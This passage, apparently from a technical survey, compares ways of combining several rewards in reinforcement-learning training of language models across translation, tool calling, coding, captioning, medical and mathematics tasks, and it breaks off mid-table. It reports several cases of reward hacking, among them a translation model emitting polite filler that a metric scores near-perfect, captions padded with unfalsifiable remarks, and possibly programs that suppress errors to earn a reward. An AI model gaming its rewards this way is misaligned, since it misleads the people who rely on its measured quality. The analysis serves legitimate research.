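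1. The model produces 16 translations of a speech segment lasting up to 67 seconds.
2. A program called SEGALE splits each translation into sentences and matches them with the reference sentences. If a sentence has no match, it gets the worst quality score, −25, and a delay of 10 seconds.
3. MetricX scores the quality of each matched sentence, and LAAL measures its delay.
4. If a sentence scores below −5 for quality, HPO replaces its delay with 10 seconds.
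5. HPO averages quality and delay over the sentences in each translation.
6. It normalises the two averages separately within the group and subtracts half the normalised delay from the normalised quality.

The following invented group of four one-sentence translations shows what the threshold changes.

| Translation | Quality | Delay | Advantage without threshold | Delay with threshold | Advantage with threshold |
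|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 2.5 s | 0.97 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| 2 | −4.0 | 2.2 s | 0.33 | 2.2 s | 1.04 |
| 3 | −6.0 | 2.3 s | −1.42 | 10 s | −1.65 |
| 4 | −5.5 | 0.6 s | 0.12 | 10 s | −1.23 |

The fourth translation is fast but poor. Normalisation alone gives it a small positive advantage, but adding the threshold makes that advantage strongly negative. The threshold also reduces the effect of the real difference in delay between the first two translations to a fifth, because the 10-second penalties increase the standard deviation. In a group with both good and bad translations, the latency reward therefore works mostly as a second quality reward. It mainly rewards speed only when all the translations pass the threshold.

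The published formula for the last step divides the latency term by the standard deviation of the quality scores. This is probably a misprint, since the text says that each reward has its own normalisation. Taken literally, it would give

$$\frac{(q_j - 0.5\,l_j) - \text{mean}(q - 0.5\,l)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

where $q_j$ and $l_j$ are the average quality and delay of translation $j$. That is summed GRPO up to a factor that is the same for the whole group, with one MetricX point always worth two seconds.

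### Comparing the ways to combine the rewards

Ouyang and colleagues trained the same model with four versions of the combined reward. All four normalise quality and delay separately. The second also limits the delay reward, following Xu and colleagues. The last two use the quality threshold. One applies it to the average over a whole speech segment, and the other applies it to each sentence.

| Training | StreamLAAL (ms) | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | BLEU |
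|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,216 | 0.735 | −4.52 | 0.626 | 44.5 |
| Normalisation only | 1,555 | 0.798 | −3.41 | 0.642 | 41.1 |
| With latency limit | 1,805 | 0.806 | −3.39 | 0.651 | 42.2 |
| With threshold per segment | 1,544 | 0.816 | −3.27 | 0.652 | 42.8 |
| With threshold per sentence (HPO) | 1,383 | 0.823 | −3.21 | 0.662 | 43.4 |

HPO was faster than the three other trained versions and scored higher on every quality measure. Normalisation alone achieved 85% of HPO's gain on MetricX, the training reward, but only 71% on xCOMET and 45% on BLEURT, which were both held-out measures.

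When the threshold applies to a whole segment's average score, a bad sentence can pass if the others are good. If nine sentences score −2 and one scores −20, the average is −3.8 and the segment passes, so the model is still rewarded for rushing the bad sentence. A threshold for each sentence assigns the bad one a delay of 10 seconds, whatever the others score.

With normalisation alone, Ouyang and colleagues' model didn't show the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw. It became slower than it was before this training. One reason for the difference may be that LAAL is harder to exploit than average lagging, and that SEGALE penalises output that matches nothing in the reference. Ouyang and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the highest quality reward on validation data, which could have hidden a collapse later in training. Their ablation shows that a threshold gives a better trade-off,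 but not that it was needed to prevent a collapse.

The differences in delay are hard to interpret. HPO's lead of 172 milliseconds over normalisation alone is well below the difference at which Polák and colleagues found StreamLAAL reliable, although they didn't test StreamLAAL with SEGALE. The evaluation also counts unmatched sentences as 10 seconds late, so two more per hundred would add about 170 milliseconds to the average delay. The comparison with the latency limit isn't entirely fair, because training was unstable with the original limit and Ouyang and colleagues used a third of the chunk size instead.

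### How strict the threshold should be

Ouyang and colleagues also varied HPO's settings, averaging five training runs for each.

| Setting | Default | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality threshold | −5 | −3 | much longer delay |
| Quality threshold | −5 | −7 or −9 | shorter delay, lower quality |
| Latency weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | longer delay |
| Latency weight | 0.5 | higher | shorter delay, lower quality |
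| Delay assigned below the threshold | 10 s | 5 s | lower quality |
| Delay assigned below the threshold | 10 s | 20 s | little change |

A threshold of −3 is probably too strict because the model's average score in the ablation was −3.21 even after training. Many sentences would never have reached the threshold, so the model would have had little incentive to translate them sooner. The threshold therefore has to suit both the metric and the model's ability, and a stronger model or a harder language pair might need a different value.

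Doubling the assigned delay had little effect because normalisation cancels most of the change in scale, as it did for the wrong-language penalty in the Chinese experiments. Halving it to 5 seconds did matter, probably because that is closer to the delays of acceptable translations.

### Six quality rewards, four metrics

The threshold only protects quality if the quality reward is sound. To choose one, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on each of six rewards, without any latency reward:

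- MetricX
- xCOMET
- Seed-X-RM, a reward model from ByteDance
- M-Prometheus, the held-out judge for CAT-Translate
- MQM, a language model that looks for translation errors, with eight ratings averaged
- VIP-LLM, a language model that decides whether each part of the translation conveys the speaker's meaning, with a majority vote over four answers

They then scored all six models with xCOMET, MetricX, BLEURT and BLEU on ten English talks translated into Chinese. The models trained on MetricX, xCOMET, MQM and VIP-LLM performed about equally well, with the MetricX model slightly ahead on most metrics. Human raters compared these four and preferred the model trained on MetricX, which became the default reward.

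Scoring each model with several metrics reveals over-optimisation of any single one. If a model has learned a quirk of xCOMET, its xCOMET score should rise much more than its other scores. Blind spots that the metrics share are harder to find this way. The human ratings help to choose between the four rewards, but even the best of them can still be exploitable.

### Polite nonsense with a near-perfect score

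Ouyang and colleagues found a clear case of over-optimisation when they replaced SEGALE with an older segmentation program, mwerSegmenter. For the English sentence "There is a technique element too", the model wrote the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored this −0.53, close to the maximum of 0. The model also replaced a sentence about a product owner with a longer series of similar phrases, which scored −0.83.

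Two weaknesses combined here. MetricX overrated text unrelated to the source, and mwerSegmenter always assigns the output to some reference sentence, however poor the match. SEGALE can leave such output unmatched, and HPO then gives it −25.

Both nonsense outputs would easily pass the −5 threshold. They would also be very fast, since a model can output "Yes, I understand." without processing the speech. A conditioned latency reward would therefore add a speed bonus to the undeserved quality score. The condition stops the model from sacrificing measured quality for speed, but it doesn't help when the quality measurement is wrong.

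Some doubts about MetricX remained even with better segmentation. At a delay of about 1.5 seconds, HPO improved on the starting model by up to 7 points on xCOMET, 1.25 on MetricX and 4 on BLEURT, but BLEU didn't show the same improvement. Ouyang and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the Chinese translations, and concluded that its scores supported their concern about reward hacking.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared 100 outputs from before and after HPO by hand. In 28 cases the new model waited for useful context and wrote a smoother translation. In another 10 it was more faithful to the source, such as when it correctly translated "counterfactual", which the starting model wrote as "contract template". In 6 cases it left something out, such as the explanation that parts of a program might contain errors "as they are grayed out". The researchers suspect that MetricX gives too much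 weight to fluency and fails to detect missing details. These results suggest that HPO improved the translations, with some over-optimisation but no collapse.

Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) interpret low BLEU scores differently in *SimPOTrans*. Their model also did well on xCOMET and MetricX but poorly on BLEU, and they attribute the low BLEU scores to a word order closer to the source. In one Chinese example, BLEU fell from 54.2 to 30.8 although the translation kept the core meaning. Their explanation is plausible for their own model, because they penalise large changes in word order. It fits HPO less well, because HPO has no such penalty and its most common improvement came from waiting and then using a more natural order. It also doesn't explain Gemini's scores.

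Tan and colleagues use no latency reward. They train on xCOMET with small penalties for reordering and repetition, and users control the delay by choosing how many seconds of speech the model receives at a time. With the same training data and base language model, their system beat a reproduced version of HPO on both xCOMET and MetricX across a range of delays. This suggests that developers may not need to balance quality against speed during training. However, the training data were mostly short utterances, which may have put HPO at a disadvantage because its designers had trained it on longer recordings. The two systems also differ in their quality reward and number of training stages, so the improvement may not be due to leaving out the latency reward.

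## Tool calling and coding: correctness alongside format, length and bugs

Translation rewards mostly come from learned scorers, so when a run fails, the cause may be either the scorer or the way the rewards were combined. Results on tool calling and coding are easier to interpret because a program can compare the output with a known answer or run it against tests. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA tested GDPO on both.

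### Format and correctness in tool calls

The tool-calling experiment trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 4,000 requests with known correct calls. Each run had 100 steps, with four answers per prompt, and the researchers repeated every run five times.

An answer earns a format reward of 1 if it has all the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward gives partial credit:

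$$r_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{n + p + v}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Here $n$ measures how well the tool names match the correct ones, $p$ does the same for parameter names, and $v$ counts the correct parameter values. $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $n + p + v$, so the reward runs from −3 to 3. For a single call with four parameters, $S_{\max}$ is 6, and one correct value is worth one point, as much as the entire format reward.

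The table gives average results on BFCL-v3, a public benchmark for tool calling. Accuracy is the mean of three parts of the benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | summed GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | summed GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
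| Qwen2.5 3B | summed GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures for both models. More than half of the smaller model's gain in accuracy came from one part of the benchmark, where the score rose from 50.6% to 55.4%. On conversations with several turns, the score stayed below 3% under every method. Liu, Dong and colleagues don't report how much these scores varied across the five runs, so the larger model's 0.6-point gain in format could be chance.

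### Why correct format fell to zero

The variant without division calculates advantages as Dr. GRPO does. During training, its correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's and higher than ordinary summed GRPO's. But its correct-format rate averaged 0% over five runs, so practically no answer in any run had the right format. The model still reached 29.3% accuracy, so the benchmark evidently accepts correct calls in other formats.

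This failure doesn't follow from the collapse argument. Liu, Dong and colleagues count slightly more distinct sets of advantages without the division than with summed GRPO, so leaving it out should work slightly better. They attribute the failure to instability, but a model that learns one reward well and fails to learn the other in every run looks more like dominance. Their count also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, whereas the correctness reward takes many values, so different combinations of rewards will less often have the same total.

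The unequal ranges are a better explanation, since the correctness reward can vary by six points and the format reward by only one. In the made-up group below, only the fourth answer has the right format. The last column leaves out GDPO's batch step.

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | Summed GRPO | Without division | Per-reward normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |
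| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −2 | −1.76 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |

Both methods that sum the rewards give the fourth answer an advantage of zero, because its format reward only offsets its worse call. Per-reward normalisation gives it the highest advantage.

However, the two summed methods always rank the answers in a group identically, so their rankings can't explain why one reached 76% correct format and the other 0%. The difference probably comes from how much each group counts. Suppose all four calls in a group are equally correct and two have the right format. The advantages are ±1 with the division and ±0.5 without it. If instead the format doesn't vary, but two calls are perfect and two are completely wrong, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it. Summed GRPO can therefore learn the format from groups in which correctness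 doesn't vary, while those groups count for very little without the division.

A low starting point would make this worse. If 4.7% of the untrained model's answers have the right format and they are spread evenly, only about 18% of groups of four contain at least one. Once early updates have eliminated these few answers, the format reward is the same for every answer and can't bring them back. This could also explain why GDPO's runs varied widely in how many steps they took to learn the format, and why the larger model, which started at 58%, gained so little from GDPO.

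Nobody has tested this account, but a simple experiment could do so by dividing the correctness reward by six. This would give both rewards the same range and leave the number of distinct advantages about the same. If the ranges are the problem, summed GRPO should then nearly match GDPO, and the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation should learn the format. If the collapse of distinct advantages is the problem, little should change. Running GDPO with a weight of six on correctness would test the reverse, since it keeps the distinct advantages but restores most of the imbalance.

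The experiment should also add the batch step to summed GRPO. GDPO differs from summed GRPO in two ways, and the published scores don't separate their effects. The batch step alone made a large difference to one of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained on tool calling.

### Pass rate, length and bugs

For coding, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems. The first reward was the share of tests the program passed. The second was a conditioned length reward, which the model earned only if the answer stayed within the length limit and the program passed every test. In some runs, they added a third reward for programs that compiled and ran without errors.

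In each cell of the table, the result for summed GRPO comes first and the result for GDPO second.

| Test set | Rewards | Tests passed | Answers over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 2 | 67.2% / 68.3% | 5.2% / 5.0% | 25.0% / 23.5% |
| CodeContests | 2 | 63.2% / 65.8% | 14.2% / 14.3% | 14.1% / 13.2% |
| Codeforces | 2 | 68.1% / 71.2% | 18.1% / 18.4% | 7.0% / 5.6% |
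| Taco | 2 | 45.1% / 48.4% | 11.8% / 10.8% | 37.7% / 36.2% |
| Apps | 3 | 68.1% / 67.8% | 11.2% / 8.5% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 3 | 65.6% / 65.6% | 19.3% / 15.8% | 3.9% / 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 3 | 69.5% / 69.4% | 16.9% / 13.6% | 2.5% / 1.8% |
| Taco | 3 | 44.4% / 45.1% | 14.7% / 10.6% | 30.0% / 28.0% |

Both methods improved greatly on the untrained model, which passed an average of 37.5% of tests and exceeded the limit in 79% of answers. GDPO did better than summed GRPO in 19 of the 24 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. No loss was larger than 0.3 points. Two were in length with two rewards, and two were in tests passed with three rewards.

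The more important change is that GDPO's lead on tests passed, which averaged 2.5 points with two rewards, practically disappeared with three. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's average from 63.4% to 62.0% and left its length violations at 12.1%. Summed GRPO passed one point more of the tests, but its length violations rose from 12.3% to 15.5%. Under GDPO with equal weights, running without errors counts as much as passing tests in any group where both vary.

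Some of the repaired programs were probably no better, either. On CodeContests, the third reward cut GDPO's share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%, but tests passed fell from 65.8% to 65.6%. Unless other programs got worse, most of those that no longer crashed must have failed the tests in some other way. A program can earn the third reward by catching every error and printing a wrong answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues don't examine whether the model learned to do this, but the pattern is typical of over-optimisation. They report repeated runs only for tool calling, so the smaller differences in coding are uncertain.

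### Image captions

GDPO is easy to try because the paper links to implementations for three common training libraries, Hugging Face's TRL, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. Other teams have since compared per-reward normalisation with summed GRPO on new tasks, and per-reward normalisation did better for four of the five models they trained.

The largest gap is in image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL models with three rewards. For the first two, precision and recall, a language model breaks each caption into single claims. Precision is the share of claims that are true of the image and refer to something a person could point to. Recall is the share of claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The third reward rates clarity, fluency and coherence, and the model receives it only if the caption is between half and twice the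 length of the reference. Precision and recall are similar to adequacy in translation, so this experiment is close to the test of adequacy against fluency that translation research still lacks.

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, CaptionQA measures how well it helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs. Higher scores are better on all three.

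| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| GDPO, no language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| GDPO, no pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Summed GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. It scored about 60 points below GDPO on CapArena, a difference that is unlikely to be measurement noise. For comparison, two of the paper's tables give scores of −12.0 and −19.0 for what appears to be the same GDPO model. However, the result is for only one model.

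Ye, Saveris and colleagues explain the failure with the collapse argument, which they extend to continuous rewards. Another possible explanation is that precision dominated the sum, since captions became shorter under summed GRPO and a short caption makes fewer claims that could be false. The paper doesn't report how much each reward varied, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

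The last row of the table shows over-optimisation. Without the rule that claims must refer to something visible, the model learned to fill its captions with remarks about a picture's calm mood or "the enduring beauty of nature", which are fluent and hard to call false. This exploited the precision reward even though GDPO normalised all three rewards, and it did about as much damage as summing them. A stricter definition of a useful claim solved the problem.

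Equal weights were not the best choice either. For their final models, Ye, Saveris and colleagues weighted precision at 0.1 and each of the other rewards at 0.3.

### Treatment plans for colon cancer

*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The model sees one line about a patient, requests further details from the medical record and has five turns to recommend a first treatment. The data came from 950 patients in San Francisco, and the researchers kept 142 of them for testing.

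OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compares each attempt with the treatment and reasoning that the patient's oncologist recorded. It awards up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. The summed reward is this total divided by 15, minus 0.4 if the attempt contains no recommendation and 0.2 if it has a formatting error. GDPO normalises each of the five parts and weights them equally.

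| Model | Untrained | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.339 | 0.571 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −0.014 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| GLM-4 9B | −0.016 | 0.531 | 0.510 |

GDPO did better on Llama and Qwen and worse on GLM. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals reflect differences between patients but not between training runs. Only the gap for Qwen is large enough to be fairly convincing.

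Most of that gap arises because Qwen finished the task more often after GDPO training, making a recommendation in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% after summed GRPO. Avoiding the 0.4 penalty more often accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.14 difference in reward, and the model also has to recommend a treatment to score well on treatment. Like the small tool-calling model, Qwen rarely met one of the requirements at the start of training. But GLM, which finished only 23% of attempts before training, learned to finish more than 95% under both methods, so a low starting point doesn't always make normalisation necessary.

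This version of GDPO also differs from the original in practice. Each update appears to use eight attempts for a single patient. If so, the batch step normalises the same group a second time and scales up the advantages in groups with conflicting rewards.

GPT-5.2 supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the evaluation had no held-out measure. Four oncologists also planned treatment for 34 of the test patients, and GPT-5.2 gave their plans an average score of 0.573, against 0.600 for the Llama model trained with GDPO and 0.537 for the one trained with summed GRPO. The judge scores agreement with one recorded decision, and an oncologist who prefers a different but reasonable treatment can lose points, so the GDPO model's higher score doesn't show that it plans treatment better than an oncologist.

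### Safety as one of five rewards

The last comparison comes from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, in which Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to talk to a simulated dementia patient who may be confused or refuse care. Three rewards score the whole conversation, and a fourth measures whether the patient's distress and resistance fall from turn to turn. The fifth, which one would not want to trade for the others, records serious safety violations, such as agreeing that the patient can take a second dose of medicine.

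The paper calls its baseline GDPO, but the printed formula has no batch step, which makes it MO-GRPO. The formula also adds the violation flag with a positive sign, which would reward violations, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

| Training | Quality of care | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0.57 | 14.1% |
| Summed GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| Per-reward normalisation | 0.74 | 7.6% |
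| Per-reward normalisation with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method (T²-GRPO) | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Normalising each reward improved both quality and safety. This is better evidence than the cancer study's, because Song and colleagues trained with three random seeds and tested with a different judge, Claude Opus 4.7. However, the test judge applied criteria similar to those used in training, and the human raters compared the full method with the baselines, so their ratings don't directly test normalisation against summing.

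A violation rate of 7.6% is still high for this use, and normalisation helps to explain it. The normalised safety rewards of safe and unsafe conversations differ by 3.3 when one conversation in ten contains a violation, but by only 2 when five in ten do, so the penalty for each violation is smaller in groups where violations are common. When five in ten contain a violation, an unsafe conversation gets −1 for safety, and +1 on one of the other four rewards is enough to offset it.

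The veto prevents this trade-off by replacing the whole advantage of an unsafe conversation with −16. In the full method, every safe conversation gets a higher advantage than that, because the other five terms each lie between −1 and 1. Adding only the veto to per-reward normalisation cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% but slightly lowered the quality of care.

The full method recovers that quality by also giving the model separate credit for each turn and replacing the standard deviation with ranks. Suppose nine of ten conversations score 0 on some reward and one scores 1. Standard normalisation gives +3 to the conversation that scored 1 and −0.33 to the others, while ranking gives +1 and −0.11, so a single unusual conversation has less effect on the update. Without the veto, these two changes also brought the quality of care to 0.82, but 6.8% of conversations still contained a violation.

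## Mathematical reasoning under a length limit: weights, conditions and constraints

A veto gives safety absolute priority, but most priorities are less strict. For example, a developer may want a model to solve mathematics problems in fewer words without getting more of them wrong. The developer can give length a smaller weight than correctness, reward short answers only when they are correct, or set a length limit and have the training algorithm adjust the weight to enforce it.

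### The cost of shorter answers

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, generating 16 answers per problem. The correctness reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The length reward was 1 for an answer of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. In the tests the models could write up to 32,000 tokens, so only their training kept the answers short.

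AIME is a hard American school competition. The averages in the table cover AIME and four other sets of problems.

| Model | Training | AIME: correct | AIME: over the limit | Average: correct | Average: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | none | 29.8% | 91.5% | 51.7% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | summed GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% | 51.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% | 55.0% | 2.4% |
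| DeepSeek-R1-7B | none | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | summed GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | summed GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% | 70.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% | 70.9% | 0.3% |

GDPO kept more answers within the length limit than summed GRPO did in all 15 comparisons (three models on five sets of problems). It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. Its lead in average accuracy was larger than one percentage point only for the smallest model.

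Every model scored lower on AIME after training, regardless of the training method. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with summed GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO, but its answers became far shorter. Before training, 85.6% of its answers were over the length limit, so at most 14.4% could have been both correct and within it.

The training curves of the smallest model show how this happened. Under both methods, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with summed GRPO. After about 400 steps of summed GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest answers grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

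GDPO controls length more tightly than GRPO on summed rewards because it normalises each reward separately. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, is too long. Its total reward is 1, the same as each wrong answer's, so GRPO gives all nine an advantage of −0.88. GDPO gives each wrong answer −0.74 and the overlong one −2.87, because breaking the limit is rare in this group.

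The higher accuracy is harder to explain. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the late decline under summed GRPO to inaccurate advantages. But when every answer in a group is within the limit, summed GRPO and GDPO give the same advantages, apart from the factor that GDPO's batch step applies to the whole batch. If 1% of answers are too long, 85% of groups contain no overlong answers. The difference in accuracy must come from the remaining groups, the batch step, the early phase when many answers were still too long, or chance.

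### Why a smaller weight hardly changed behaviour

Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried to give correctness priority by lowering the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of AIME answers over the limit, which went from 2.1% to 2.3% with summed GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised the shares, to 4.9% and 3.9%. At that weight, AIME accuracy was 53.3% with summed GRPO and 54.7% with GDPO, better than at a weight of 1 but below the untrained model's 55.4%.

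Their explanation is that staying within the limit is much easier than solving the problems, so the model learns it first whatever its weight. In summed GRPO, the length reward's weight also has no effect when all 16 answers to a problem are wrong or all are correct. Only the length reward can vary within such a group, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its weight. The model then gets the same push towards short answers at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1.

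Where both rewards vary, any weight between 0 and 1 ranks the answers in the same order: correct and within the limit, correct but overlong, wrong but within the limit, and wrong and overlong. Lowering the weight changes only the distances between them.

GDPO normalises the length reward before multiplying it by its weight, so the weight doesn't cancel within the group, and halving it weakens the push towards short answers. But when every answer to a problem is wrong, the correctness reward provides no opposing push, so the model can still end up within the limit. The weight then affects how quickly answers shorten more than their final length.

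### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

A conditioned length reward removes the incentive to give short wrong answers:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer has at most 4,000 tokens and is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The next table compares the total rewards.

| Answer | Plain, weight 1 | Plain, weight 0.5 | Conditioned, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
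| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all the answers to a problem are wrong, they now get the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to stop reasoning sooner. If the first reward is graded, the developer sets a threshold it must reach before the second reward counts. The live speech translation system, for example, rewards speed only for sentences of acceptable quality.

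Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the weight experiment with this reward. Each cell gives the share of correct AIME answers, then the share of responses over the length limit.

| Weight on length | Summed GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | Summed GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
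| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the conditioned reward and a weight of 1, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model, and the share of answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 4.6-point gain over the plain reward is between one and two problems. Average accuracy over all five sets is better evidence, and it rose from 68.8% to 70.4%.

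Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that summed GRPO does not gain accuracy from the looser limit. This holds at a weight of 1, where its average accuracy stayed at 68.3%, but not at 0.5, where it reached 70.4%. GDPO reached the same 70.4% at a weight of 1, with 4.9% of its answers over the limit, compared with 17.1% for summed GRPO at 0.5.

They also report that the model responds more predictably to the weight once the reward is conditioned. The figures for summed GRPO support this, but with GDPO, nearly all the change in length on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and AIME accuracy did not improve at any lower weight.

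The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists conditional length penalties as one of the key strategies for protecting reasoning quality. *APR* (2026) describes two methods that link length to correctness less directly. ShorterBetter uses the length of the shortest correct answer in the group as the target, and A-DLP adjusts the penalty based on the accuracy gap between the model and a reference model.

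*What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness, but advises against normalising them alongside the correctness reward. This advice rests on four failed runs with per-reward normalisation, the first of which used five rewards. The runs are weak evidence, because one was unstable and crashed, and another, which did condition its extra rewards, ran out of memory. The guide also expands GDPO as "Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization", so it may have tested a different method. The results on AIME suggest that developers can combine conditioning with normalisation, since the best run applied both to the length reward.

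### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight can be wrong for part of training because the model learns some goals sooner than others. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two rules that adjust the weights in response to progress. They tested both mainly on Qwen3-8B with three binary rewards for mathematics: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The conciseness reward compares an answer's length with the average of earlier answers. The clarity reward checks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

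They also argue that fixed weights can't reach every good compromise. For example, three models might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. The third is a real compromise, since neither of the others beats it on both goals. But with weights of $w$ and $1-w$, the third totals 0.4 while one of the others always totals at least 0.5, so no fixed weights would select the third.

The hypervolume-guided rule keeps the developer's weights and rewards progress on the whole set of goals:

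1. It scores the model on validation data and stores the scores.
2. After each update, it scores the new version and calculates $\Delta HV$, the increase in hypervolume. Hypervolume is the volume of all combinations of scores that at least one stored version matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point.
3. It multiplies every total reward in the next step by $0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$, which lies between 0.5 and 2.
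4. If the hypervolume has grown, it stores the new version's scores.

This multiplier is the same for every answer in a step, so it can't shift priority from one goal to another. With GRPO it should have no effect on the advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. In algorithms without this division, it acts like a changing learning rate.

The gradient-based rule does change the weights. For each goal $i$, let $J_i$ be the average reward the model earns and $\nabla J_i$ its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise $J_i$ fastest. The rule starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

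1. It calculates a gradient for each goal from the current batch, using only the model's middle layers to save computing.
2. It calculates each goal's influence, $I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$. This is the squared length of the goal's own gradient plus its agreement with the other goals' gradients.
3. It multiplies $w_i$ by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits the change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
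4. It trains the model on the sum of the rewards with the new weights.

The formula comes from asking which weights would most improve the unweighted sum of all the goals in the next step, so it assumes that the goals matter equally. To a first approximation, that improvement is proportional to $\sum_i w_i I_i$, so weight moves to the goals with the largest $I_i$.

It is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, giving more weight to those with larger numbers. Suppose two goals have gradients of (2, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Their influences are 3 and 0.25, and with $\eta/\mu = 0.1$ the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.57 and 0.43. Doubling the first reward's scale would change its gradient to (4, 0), the influences to 14 and −0.75, and the weights to 0.81 and 0.19. Scale didn't matter in the experiments because all the rewards were 0 or 1.

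During training, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The model learned conciseness quickly, and this goal pulled it in a different direction from accuracy and clarity. A model trained only for accuracy and one trained only for clarity stayed similar, while one trained only for conciseness moved away from both.

The next table gives the GRPO results. The three sets of fixed weights are accuracy-focused (0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for each other goal), equal, and efficiency-focused (0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each other goal). Each figure is an average over the versions from one run that no other version beat on all the goals.

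| Learning rate | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | fixed, accuracy | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| Constant | same, hypervolume-guided | 85.0% | 619 | 97.0% |
| Constant | fixed, equal | 83.2% | 687 | 93.5% |
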